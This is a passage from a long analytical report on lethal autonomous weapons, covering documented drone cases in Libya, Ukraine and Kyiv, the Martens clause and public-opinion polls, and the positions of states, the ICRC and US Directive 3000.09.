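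The treaty allows a soldier to set off a similar explosive by remote control when an enemy approaches, but it bans the version that the victim sets off. This gives the wide claim some support. However, the treaty also permits mines designed for vehicles, and nobody decides on the particular target there either, so the lack of a decision cannot have been the only reason for the ban. The number of civilian victims and the length of time the mines stayed dangerous also mattered. A drone does not stay dangerous for as long, because its search ends when its battery runs out.

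Even this ban weakened in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

### Weapons that hunt for radars

A Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. CEPA considers it predictable because its operator chooses the area and the radio frequencies in advance, but accepts that it could still harm people near the radar it targets. In nine hours, an air-defence crew could drive their radar from an empty hillside to a hospital car park.

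Older missiles such as the American AGM-88, which Ukraine has used against Russian air defences, also home in on radar signals, but they fly for minutes rather than hours. Even a short flight can end in the wrong place. In April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, one of these missiles strayed into Bulgaria, which was not at war, and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, injuring nobody.

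Descriptions of the Harpy's capabilities are easier to find than accounts of its use. Azerbaijan's well-documented strikes on Armenian forces in 2020 involved a later Israeli model, the Harop, which sends video to an operator who can call off the attack. Because so few Harpy strikes have been publicly reported, the absence of a known disaster in its more than thirty years on sale is only weak evidence that it is safe.

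### What the United Nations wrote about Libya

The most famous case of a machine choosing its own target rests on three sentences in the main text of a 548-page report by the United Nations panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya (2021). The report describes how Turkish weapons and advisers helped the government in Tripoli defeat Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by piloted drones "or" by lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without needing a data connection, and that both kinds of drone continually harassed the retreating units.

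The passage gives no date, place or victim for any strike by a Kargu-2, and the word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 hit any of the convoys. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one at the time, and "remotely engaged" suggests, if anything, that a person was controlling it. The panel had little reason to settle how the drone chose its targets. Its job was to show that Turkey had broken the embargo, and for that it needed only evidence that the drone had reached Libya.

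Newspapers and broadcasters noticed the passage about two months later. *New Scientist* reported that drones might have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time. National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, went further, writing in a headline that the report suggested Libya saw the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone, although the passage's three sentences do not mention a death.

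The drone's maker, STM, says that the Kargu-2 needs an operator to approve an attack. CEPA reports that an engineer who worked on the drone said the same in private, though neither source is neutral. CEPA also points out that the panel produced no evidence that the autonomous mode was used. There is good evidence that Kargu-2s reached Libya, and some probably attacked there. The claim that one attacked a target it had found for itself is an inference from a sentence about programming.

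Even if the inference is right, we can't tell whether anyone had planned the attack. The United Nations panel says Turkish advisers had given the Tripoli forces professional planning with phased objectives, so the pursuit was probably part of a planned operation. But the panel doesn't say whether the crews set an area or a time limit before each launch. The same report lists a Harpy among the weapons that reached Libya that year. Almost no headlines mentioned it, although a Harpy needs no operator to find its target.

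### Finishing an attack after the link is gone

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where reconnaissance had spotted a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third crew then sent a Bumblebee, a small drone with its own guidance software. The navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, and the pilot switched control to the software. The Bumblebee lost contact with the crew on the way down, but it kept the warehouse in view and flew into its wall. A second drone filmed the explosion, but nobody knows whether it hurt any Russians.

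The Bumblebee's maker claims in documents that the drone has made more than 1,000 combat flights, and other Ukrainian drones now also have its target lock function. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says target lock is useful even without jamming, because a steep dive can break a drone's satellite connection (UNIAN, *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, relaying a report by Business Insider).

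Neither the narrow nor the wide claim is an objection to target lock, because people chose the warehouse and the software only completed the attack they had started.

Operation Spiderweb is harder to classify. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several airfields, hitting 41 aircraft by its own count. Just Security reports that operators picked the final targets on their screens. Ukraine also said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route and armed their warheads when they detected a target. If so, the software may have chosen which aircraft a few of them hit. But the planners had selected the airfields and the types of bomber long in advance, so even those strikes would belong with the Harpy's, not with unplanned attacks.

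### Drones that are said to choose

Accounts conflict on how much human control there is over Ukraine's Hornet, a drone for strikes far behind the front. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports a BBC interview with Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes. He said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away", where AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. That description makes the Hornet sound like the Harpy, but with trucks as its targets. Zhluktenko, however, lists the Hornet among the drones with target lock, and says that every system now on the battlefield still has a person in the loop to a large extent.

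Both could be right. The Hornet carries a satellite terminal, so software could find a truck, a person 100 miles away could approve the attack, and the software could then complete the dive. Some units may also let the drone continue on its own when the connection fails. The videos that armies publish don't show whether anyone approved the attack, since footage of a truck with a box drawn round it looks the same either way.

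An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says it is technically possible for an operator to guide a drone to the target area and for the drone to then search for the target alone. He warns that a drone that had to fly 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

Most claims about Russian drones come from Ukrainian officials. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, and Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the government, reported in July 2026 that a Molniya, another Russian attack drone, had struck a Ukrainian site with no pilot. Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) repeated his statement in Russia. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) states as fact that Russian drones and missiles can lock on to targets and continue after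 losing contact with their operators, but it cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some weapons search for and choose their own targets.

Rob Lee, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, says that Russia is using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans against Kyiv. He adds, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), that the drones' target recognition makes a significant number of mistakes.

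Wreckage can be misleading evidence of AI use. In March 2026 a drone crashed near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv. It looked like a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, and had coloured circles on its body like those on the V2U, so some analysts concluded that Russia was using AI swarms against the capital. Geekweek's *Roje AI czy dezinformacja?* reports that Beskrestnov rejected this. He argued that a Lancet's battery could not carry it that far and that another drone had probably dropped the wreck there to cause alarm.

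### Kyiv in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones. UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026) gives the Ukrainian Air Force's count of 29 in five hours. By the next day, the death toll had reached ten in Kyiv and at least 24 across Ukraine, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds of drones* (2026).

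Beskrestnov blamed the drones' fallback software. He said Ukraine had jammed both satellite navigation and radio control over the capital, so the drones were relying on autonomous guidance and hitting the city "at random" (Interfax-Ukraine, *Beskrestnov*). The Financial Times, as cited in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), reported that under the standard program, a drone that cannot find its target because of jamming keeps searching until it runs out of fuel. Under another program, it strikes anywhere. Analysts and Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that such a drone might attack any building in the city.

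If this is accurate, it is the closest case on public record to the attack that the narrow claim forbids. People planned the raid and perhaps gave each drone a first target, but once a drone loses that target and picks another building, nobody has considered who is inside. The commanders could hardly call this an accident, because they know that Kyiv is under heavy jamming and they chose what the drone does there.

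The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. No published account links a particular death to a building that software selected. On 3 December a drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed four people, but it could have been off course, or someone could have aimed it there. The Air Force says that some of the damage on 2 December came from drones that its own defences had shot down. "Autonomous guidance" can also mean only that a weapon compares camera pictures with a stored map to find its way to a place that people chose, as American Tomahawk missiles did in the 1980s.

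Beskrestnov had an interest too, since he was arguing that Ukraine needed more imported interceptor missiles. But he is well informed, and in March he had dismissed a story about AI drones that would have served Ukraine's interests. Investigators could test his account by recovering the onboard computers and reading the fallback instructions. Until someone publishes such an analysis, his account is a plausible but unconfirmed report from one side of the war.

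### Sudan and elsewhere

Both sides in Sudan's civil war use armed drones heavily. In September 2025 a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people. No published investigation seems to have shown that a drone in Sudan found its own target. That may be because no drone did, or because few investigators can reach the wreckage. Remotely piloted drones can kill this many people, so the death toll is not evidence of autonomy.

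### What armies gain

Armies have four practical reasons for wanting weapons that act alone, and each of them appears somewhere in this record.

| Reason | What the weapon must do alone | What people can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fire within seconds, as the Phalanx does | The kind of target, and which friendly ships and aircraft to keep clear |
| Jamming | Finish an attack, as the Bumblebee does, or search an area | The target itself, or the area, time limit and target profile |
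| Too few operators | Search or attack without a pilot for each drone | One set of limits for a whole group of drones |
| Protection of crews | Nothing, as long as a remote link works | Everything they would settle for a crewed attack |

Speed and jamming are good reasons to release a weapon without a live link to a person. They also count against the wide claim whenever the weapon has to find its target after losing the link. But neither requires an attack without a plan. A ship's crew can't know when a missile will come, but they know what one looks like on radar and can prepare for it.

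The shortage of operators is a more serious problem. UNIAN reports that Ukraine hopes to offset Russia's larger numbers by reducing the decisions each operator has to make, so that one person might run many drones at once. CEPA likewise expects autonomy to relieve operators who have more data than they can handle. An army with too few pilots probably has too few planners as well, but planning takes much less labour per drone than flying does. An officer who spends an hour checking an area and writing the limits for 50 drones spends 72 seconds per drone.

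An army would still lose something by insisting on a plan. For example, a drone sent to attack supply trucks on a certain road might pass a missile launcher ten kilometres outside its area while the enemy is jamming its link. Under the narrow claim, the drone would have to leave the launcher alone, and the launcher might fire on a town that night. Commanders can reduce this loss by adding launchers to the target list and drawing a larger area, provided their staff know enough about who lives there. They can't eliminate it, and an enemy who works out where the limits are will park launchers just beyond them.

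This is a real military argument for release without a plan, and it will appeal most to the side that is losing. But none of the better-documented weapons depends on such release. The Phalanx, the Harpy and the Bumblebee all work within limits that people set in advance.

Jamming also forces designers to decide what a drone should do when it has lost both its link and its target. It can turn back, disarm itself or come down in a field, but each wastes an expensive flight. If Beskrestnov is right about Kyiv, Russia chose to have the drone keep searching for a target.

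## Public opinion and the appeal to public conscience

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In cases that treaties do not cover, a provision called the Martens clause keeps civilians and fighters under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics argue that weapons that choose their own targets violate both humanity and conscience, and they cite opinion polls as part of their evidence.

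### A compromise from 1899

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the great powers wanted a treaty that spelled out the rights of occupying armies, while smaller states thought the proposed rules gave their people too little protection. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens broke the deadlock by proposing a clause under which people would keep some protection even in cases the treaty did not cover. Versions of the clause now appear in the Geneva Conventions, in Additional Protocol I and in most treaties that have banned weapons since 1925.

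*Heed the Call* (2018), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the Martens Clause applies to autonomous weapons because existing law covers them only in general terms. It argues that these weapons fail the clause's test of humanity because a machine has no compassion and cannot value a life. As evidence of public conscience, it cites polls, open letters from experts and statements by governments. Mauri, a legal scholar who has studied the Holy See's call for a ban, also thinks the clause may give the moral case against autonomous killing some legal standing.

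It is debatable whether the treaty rules on attack leave a gap for the clause to fill. They already forbid launching a drone without checking the area, so the clause adds little to the narrow claim. It matters more for the wide claim, which those rules do not support.

### Banning a weapon or interpreting a rule

Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On the most cautious reading, it is a reminder that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it, since customary law still applies. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. On the most ambitious reading, humanity and conscience are legal standards in their own right, and a weapon that violates either is unlawful.

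The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position on the Martens Clause, arguing that when the meaning of a rule is in doubt, courts should choose the interpretation that fits humanity and public conscience. Sparrow, writing for the ICRC (2017), describes a similar "moderate" view, in which the clause can support an interpretation of a treaty but cannot by itself support a specific prohibition. He leaves the choice between readings of the clause to lawyers.

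The ICRC and Sari disagree about whether a machine may carry out part of an attacker's duty to verify a target. Even under the middle position, a court that found the treaty unclear on this point could rely on public conscience to require that a person do it. The United States has told other governments that the clause doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, though it accepts that humanity and conscience are relevant to the ethical debate.

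Human Rights Watch's best precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. Campaigners in the 1990s called them abhorrent to the conscience of humanity, and the ICRC publicised photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. In 1995, states adopted a protocol banning the lasers. They would have had less reason to negotiate one if they had thought the Martens Clause already outlawed the weapon. The case is therefore good evidence that appeals to conscience can lead governments to negotiate a ban, but weak evidence that public conscience can make a weapon illegal without a treaty.

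### Polls from 2013 to 2020

Human Rights Watch cites four polls, each of which found a majority against the weapons or in favour of banning them:

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | American adults | Their view of the "trend toward using" fully autonomous weapons | 55% opposed |
| Open Roboethics Initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | Their view of developing and using the weapons | 56% opposed |
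| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | Their view of using the weapons, after reading that the UN was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral issues | 56% opposed |
| Belgian national survey, 2018 | About 1,000 people | Whether Belgium should support efforts to ban the weapons | 60% agreed, 23% disagreed |

Ipsos also ran several polls for Human Rights Watch, then the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Algorithmic Aversion*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reports that about 61% of respondents in these polls opposed autonomous weapons. In the 2020 poll, about 66% of opponents said letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, and about 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable.

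### Nine countries in 2026

A more recent survey separates autonomous killing from other military uses of AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) had Ipsos question 9,000 adults online, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). They also rated their agreement with several statements of principle from 1 to 7.

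The least popular use in every country was an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". But its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. These are the averages for three of the uses and one of the principles in eight of the countries:

| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control |
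|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

In China, the ninth country, average support across all six uses was 5.39, higher than anywhere else.

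People were more willing to let AI find targets than to let it destroy them, which fits the distinction between helping to choose targets and deciding to fire. They also agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death, yet gave the autonomous system a middling score, which is harder to explain. The wording may be part of the reason, since "defence system" sounds protective and "enemy units" could mean vehicles or missiles. Some respondents may also have thought that people who build and switch on a system control it. Jungherr and colleagues expect a question about an offensive weapon would have brought out more principled opposition.

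People also agree easily with broad statements. In Taiwan, respondents tended to agree that military force is never justified (5.48), but also that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31). An average of 6 for a moral principle therefore doesn't show that people would apply it in a particular case.

General optimism about AI predicted approval of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted disapproval. People more willing to use military force also viewed military AI more favourably overall, as did those who saw greater risks in AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who fear AI may want their own side to have it because they expect rivals to use it.

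The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons or of the wars fought with them. Ipsos finished the interviews on 2 March 2026, days after the war with Iran began and around the time of the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. The results can't show how either event affected opinion.

### What soldiers think

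Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed to these weapons than the general public was, even though the weapons could keep soldiers out of danger. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, at 73%.

That figure may rest on very few people. Active-duty troops make up about half a percent of American adults, so an ordinary national sample of 1,000 would include about five of them. The survey also predates the wide use of small attack drones in Ukraine, which may have changed soldiers' views. The West Point experiment is no substitute, because it measured how cadets used a machine's advice, not whether they would approve of letting a machine attack alone.

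### When the question changes

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how far opposition depends on context. One group of Americans answered a question much like Carpenter's, without added context. By Carpenter's account of Horowitz's data, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Other groups read about circumstances in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition made autonomous weapons violate the Martens clause.

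Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had given people reasons to support the weapons but no comparable reasons to oppose them, such as civilian deaths or machines running out of control. In her view, he had measured when people will set conscience aside for practical reasons. Her own survey had asked people to explain their answers. Most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

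Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that he had not claimed to measure conscience. Some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others, though none had read that they were worse. He also pointed out that most people know little about these weapons, so a survey may record opinions they form on the spot. The 2026 study gives this some support, since about a third of French respondents did not rate the autonomous defence system. But in Carpenter's survey, people who followed the news closely were more opposed than others, so opposition does not come only from ignorance.

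Opposition may also weaken if the enemy already has the weapons. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News about a talk by Horowitz, quotes him as saying that moral qualms "go away" when people learn that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. His remark includes no figures, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

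Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka directly tested the effect of a lower risk of error. In June 2022, they gave 999 Americans a story about a United Nations operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. In the story, a commander planning to strike a suspected training camp in a nearby village could send either a drone whose pilot would choose what to hit or one whose software would. The researchers varied the stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

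Only 7% of those who received no information about the risk preferred the autonomous drone. When the risks were equal, the odds of preferring it doubled, which implies support of about 13%. When the autonomous drone's risk was slightly lower, the odds were ten times those in the equal-risk group, which implies support of about 61%. Support was about 66% when the autonomous drone was much safer, but the difference between these last two groups could be due to chance.

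A separate sample of 300 Americans helps explain the low starting point. On average, they guessed that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target, compared with 37% for the piloted one. Even those who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the piloted one.

Accountability had less effect. Respondents who read that officers would answer for unlawful deaths were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than those who read only that the risks were equal. In another sample of 1,037 Americans, most thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it. Rosendorf and colleagues also found limited evidence that people who cared more about human dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

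### Can a shifting opinion be a conscience?

Carpenter is right that a practical preference differs from a moral judgement. But her objection to Horowitz doesn't work against *Algorithmic Aversion*, where support rose because the machine was less likely to kill civilians by mistake. Sparing civilians is a moral reason, and it is the main one Arkin gives for building these weapons.

A change of opinion can also reflect new information rather than a weak conscience. Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to put civilians at unnecessary risk. She will choose the pilot while she believes machines make more mistakes, and the machine once she believes pilots do. Her principle has not changed, but because it is about protecting civilians, it does not support a permanent rule against autonomy.

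Some people may accept such a rule. About a third of the Americans surveyed still chose the pilot when the autonomous drone was much less likely to hit civilians, though some of them may have doubted the figures. That is a substantial minority, but it is hard to call their view the public conscience.

A majority would not settle the matter either. In a study discussed on Duck of Minerva, the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a nuclear strike that would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians. A conventional strike would have killed 100, but was half as likely to destroy the target. 52% were willing to approve the nuclear strike. Few lawyers would conclude that public conscience therefore permits it under the Martens clause, and by the same reasoning a poll can't ban a weapon under that clause.

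Human Rights Watch accepts that polls alone are not enough, partly because the wording affects the answers. It gives more weight to experts who have thought about the question at length, such as the more than 3,500 scientists who, by June 2018, had signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban. The signatories selected themselves, however, and nobody counts those who read the letter and disagree. Human Rights Watch also treats governments' support for human control as support for banning weapons without it. But governments can all support "human control" while disagreeing about whether a careful launch order provides it, which weakens that inference.

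### The question the polls leave out

Respondents in these surveys were never asked to compare a planned attack with an unplanned one. The older polls were about fully autonomous weapons in general, and the 2026 question about a defence system could describe anything from a Phalanx to a patrolling drone, so respondents had to imagine the details.

The Boko Haram story comes closest to testing the wide claim, because the commander had already chosen the camp. Nearly everyone who knew nothing about the risks still wanted a pilot to choose what to hit, so planning the attack was not enough to make people prefer the machine to a pilot. But most people chose the machine once they read that it was less likely to hit civilians, and the wide claim would forbid that choice.

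Researchers could test what people object to by describing the same drone attacking the same truck in four ways, with the same risk to civilians each time. In two versions, a commander has checked the area and limited the flight to forty minutes. In the other two, the drone has launched on a timetable and nobody has checked anything. An operator approves the attack in only one version of each pair. If people objected mainly to the unchecked attack without an operator, their views would fit the narrow claim that attacks with neither planning nor human approval are wrong. If they objected just as strongly to the planned attack without an operator, their views would fit the wider claim that any attack without human approval is wrong.

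## Who opposes what, and what governments have agreed

Most governments and campaigners who take a position on autonomous weapons say that people must keep control over the use of force. They disagree about whether a commander who sets careful limits and then lets a weapon find its own targets still has that control. Their positions are easier to compare by the attacks each would forbid than by the phrases they use.

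### What the critics would ban

The ICRC has made one of the most detailed proposals. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and any designed or used to attack people directly. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal within the limits on target, area, time and situation that the ICRC derives from the law of war, and a limit on the scale of the attack. Someone would have to supervise them and be able to stop them in time, and some weapons would also have to destroy or disable themselves.

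An attack that nobody planned would fail these conditions, because somebody has to set the limits and check the area. The ICRC would therefore forbid everything the narrow claim forbids, and some planned attacks too. For example, a commander who knows that only enemy soldiers remain in a trench might send a drone to attack anyone it finds there in the next ten minutes. The narrow claim allows this, but the ICRC would ban it because the drone's target profile describes people. The ICRC would still let a Phalanx fire at a missile, so it doesn't hold the wide claim.

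The ICRC wants these rules soon. It argues that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely used the weapon, citing blinding lasers and the exploding bullets that states renounced in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Autonomous weapons only partly fit that pattern, because the Phalanx and the Harpy have existed for decades. But confirmed cases of machines choosing people as targets, or searching populated areas, are still rare, so a treaty could come before those uses spread.

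Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning "killer robots", which it defined in 2021 as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition it used to coordinate, also wants a binding treaty. The scope of such a ban depends on what counts as meaningful control. The ban is close to the narrow claim if a careful launch order is enough, but it amounts to the wide claim if a person has to choose each target.

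UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, when his term ends. Some news reports say his deadline was only for starting negotiations. He has called for clear prohibitions and restrictions, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and the UN has warned about systems that operate without adequate human judgement and control. Like the ICRC, he would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

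The Holy See was already asking for new law in 2021, four years before Leo XIV became pope. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Leo has urged governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. This argument is about when to act and doesn't settle which attacks a treaty should forbid. If the Holy See objects to machines killing people at all, careful planning would not remove the objection.

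Among researchers, Asaro defends the wide claim, with a possible exception for missile defence. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, has criticised governments for still talking while the weapons are, in his words, enabling atrocities. He clearly wants governments to act, but his criticism is consistent with either claim.

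### States that do not want a binding treaty

About 100 states supported binding rules when governments met in Geneva in November 2026, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. In 2021, Human Rights Watch named those three countries and India as mainly responsible for blocking negotiations.

One reason the United States gives is that the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. In 2016 it told other governments that it had left its own standard flexible for this reason, according to Just Security. This is a good objection to the wide claim, because a ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile, while a staff officer may have days to study a bridge. It is a poor objection to the narrow claim, because it is hard to think of a situation where it would be right for nobody to have considered the attack at all.

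The other American reason is competition. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. Fear of falling behind could equally be a reason for a treaty that restrains both sides, but each side would have to trust that the other was complying. Compliance would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. A drone that needs an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and inspectors cannot easily check which software setting an army will use in a war.

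CNA reports that advocacy groups blame Russia for most of the obstruction, and says Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop the weapons, though this is an outside account of their motives. Both Russia and Israel have an interest in avoiding strict limits. Israeli industry makes the Harpy, which can search for hours, and Russia may already be using drones that choose their own targets, if Ukrainian officials are right. These interests are a reason to look closely at both governments' arguments, though they don't show that the arguments are wrong.

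China's position is harder to classify. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted it among 40 states that wanted new law, but China wanted that law to cover only the weapons' use. A ban on use alone would let a country develop the weapons, build thousands of them and train its forces with them, so that they were ready on the first day of a war. The ban's effect would also depend heavily on how it defined an autonomous weapon. If it covered only weapons that nobody could stop after launch, for instance, an army could avoid it by adding an abort button.

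| Position | Who holds it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Wide claim | Asaro | Might exempt missile defence |
| Narrow claim | Heyns, by 2017 | Accepted autonomous weapons under meaningful human control |
| Narrow claim and more | ICRC | Would also ban weapons that target people or that users cannot predict |
| Narrow or wide, depending on what counts as control | Human Rights Watch, Guterres | Both want a binding treaty |
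| New binding rules, with no clear choice between the claims | Stop Killer Robots, the Holy See, Tegmark, about 100 states | Some of them may hold the wide claim |
| New law on use only | China, in 2021 | Would leave development legal |
| No binding treaty | United States, Russia, Israel | The United States has its own rules |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main standard in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define what level is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase from the 2012 edition without making it clearer.

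The directive is more specific about procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon goes into service, it needs approval again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the one for research. Among other things, they must verify that:

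- the weapon's design, and later its controls and training, let people exercise the required judgement;
- the weapon completes its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise stops or asks for further input;
- the weapon's design and the plans for using it take account of risks to anything that is not a target;
- testers have examined it, or will examine it, in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it;
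- lawyers have reviewed it.

Before the weapon enters service, the officials must also confirm that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail. If the army later substantially changes the algorithm, the intended targets or the places where it plans to use the weapon, the approval process starts again.

These are serious checks, but none is a ban. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose public opinion surveys are described above, ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

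The rule on time and area comes closest to the narrow claim, because a weapon can stay within its commander's intentions only if the commander has formed some. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intended a drone to search a whole province until its fuel ran out would satisfy this rule. The directive also requires everyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Launching a drone into an area that nobody has checked would break the law of war, and therefore this requirement.

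Four attacks show how the positions differ:

| Attack | Narrow claim | Wide claim | ICRC proposal | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervised Phalanx fires at an incoming missile | Allowed | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed within limits | Allowed without senior review |
| A crew sends a supervised munition after enemy radars in a small, empty area for half an hour | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed within limits | Allowed after senior review |
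| A crew sends the same kind of munition after enemy soldiers there | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed after senior review |
| A drone on factory settings attacks whatever fits its profile, in an area nobody has checked | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden through the law of war |

The directive and the ICRC's proposal differ most over the third attack. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review only if they attack equipment, so it treats people as a more sensitive target. But it lets senior officials approve weapons that attack people, while the ICRC would ban those weapons.

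According to Just Security, there are no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. Some projects could eventually produce such a weapon, and Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

### The doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the public learned of the change from Bloomberg. The document is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. The new chapter on the future of targeting foresees AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. It also says that relying only on AI would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and that the armed forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't supply.

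A Pentagon official responded that the department keeps a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official described current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the assurance leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical, and the claim about AI is true only if "AI" excludes the Phalanx in its automatic mode.

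AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. He added that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Bradley's condition is about reliability and intention. An army could meet it without anyone approving each target, but not without planning, since nobody can check whether a weapon did what was intended if nobody intended anything specific.

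### The order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The paragraph that orders the update doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A weapon that an operator can watch and switch off would meet that definition even if the operator never chose its targets.

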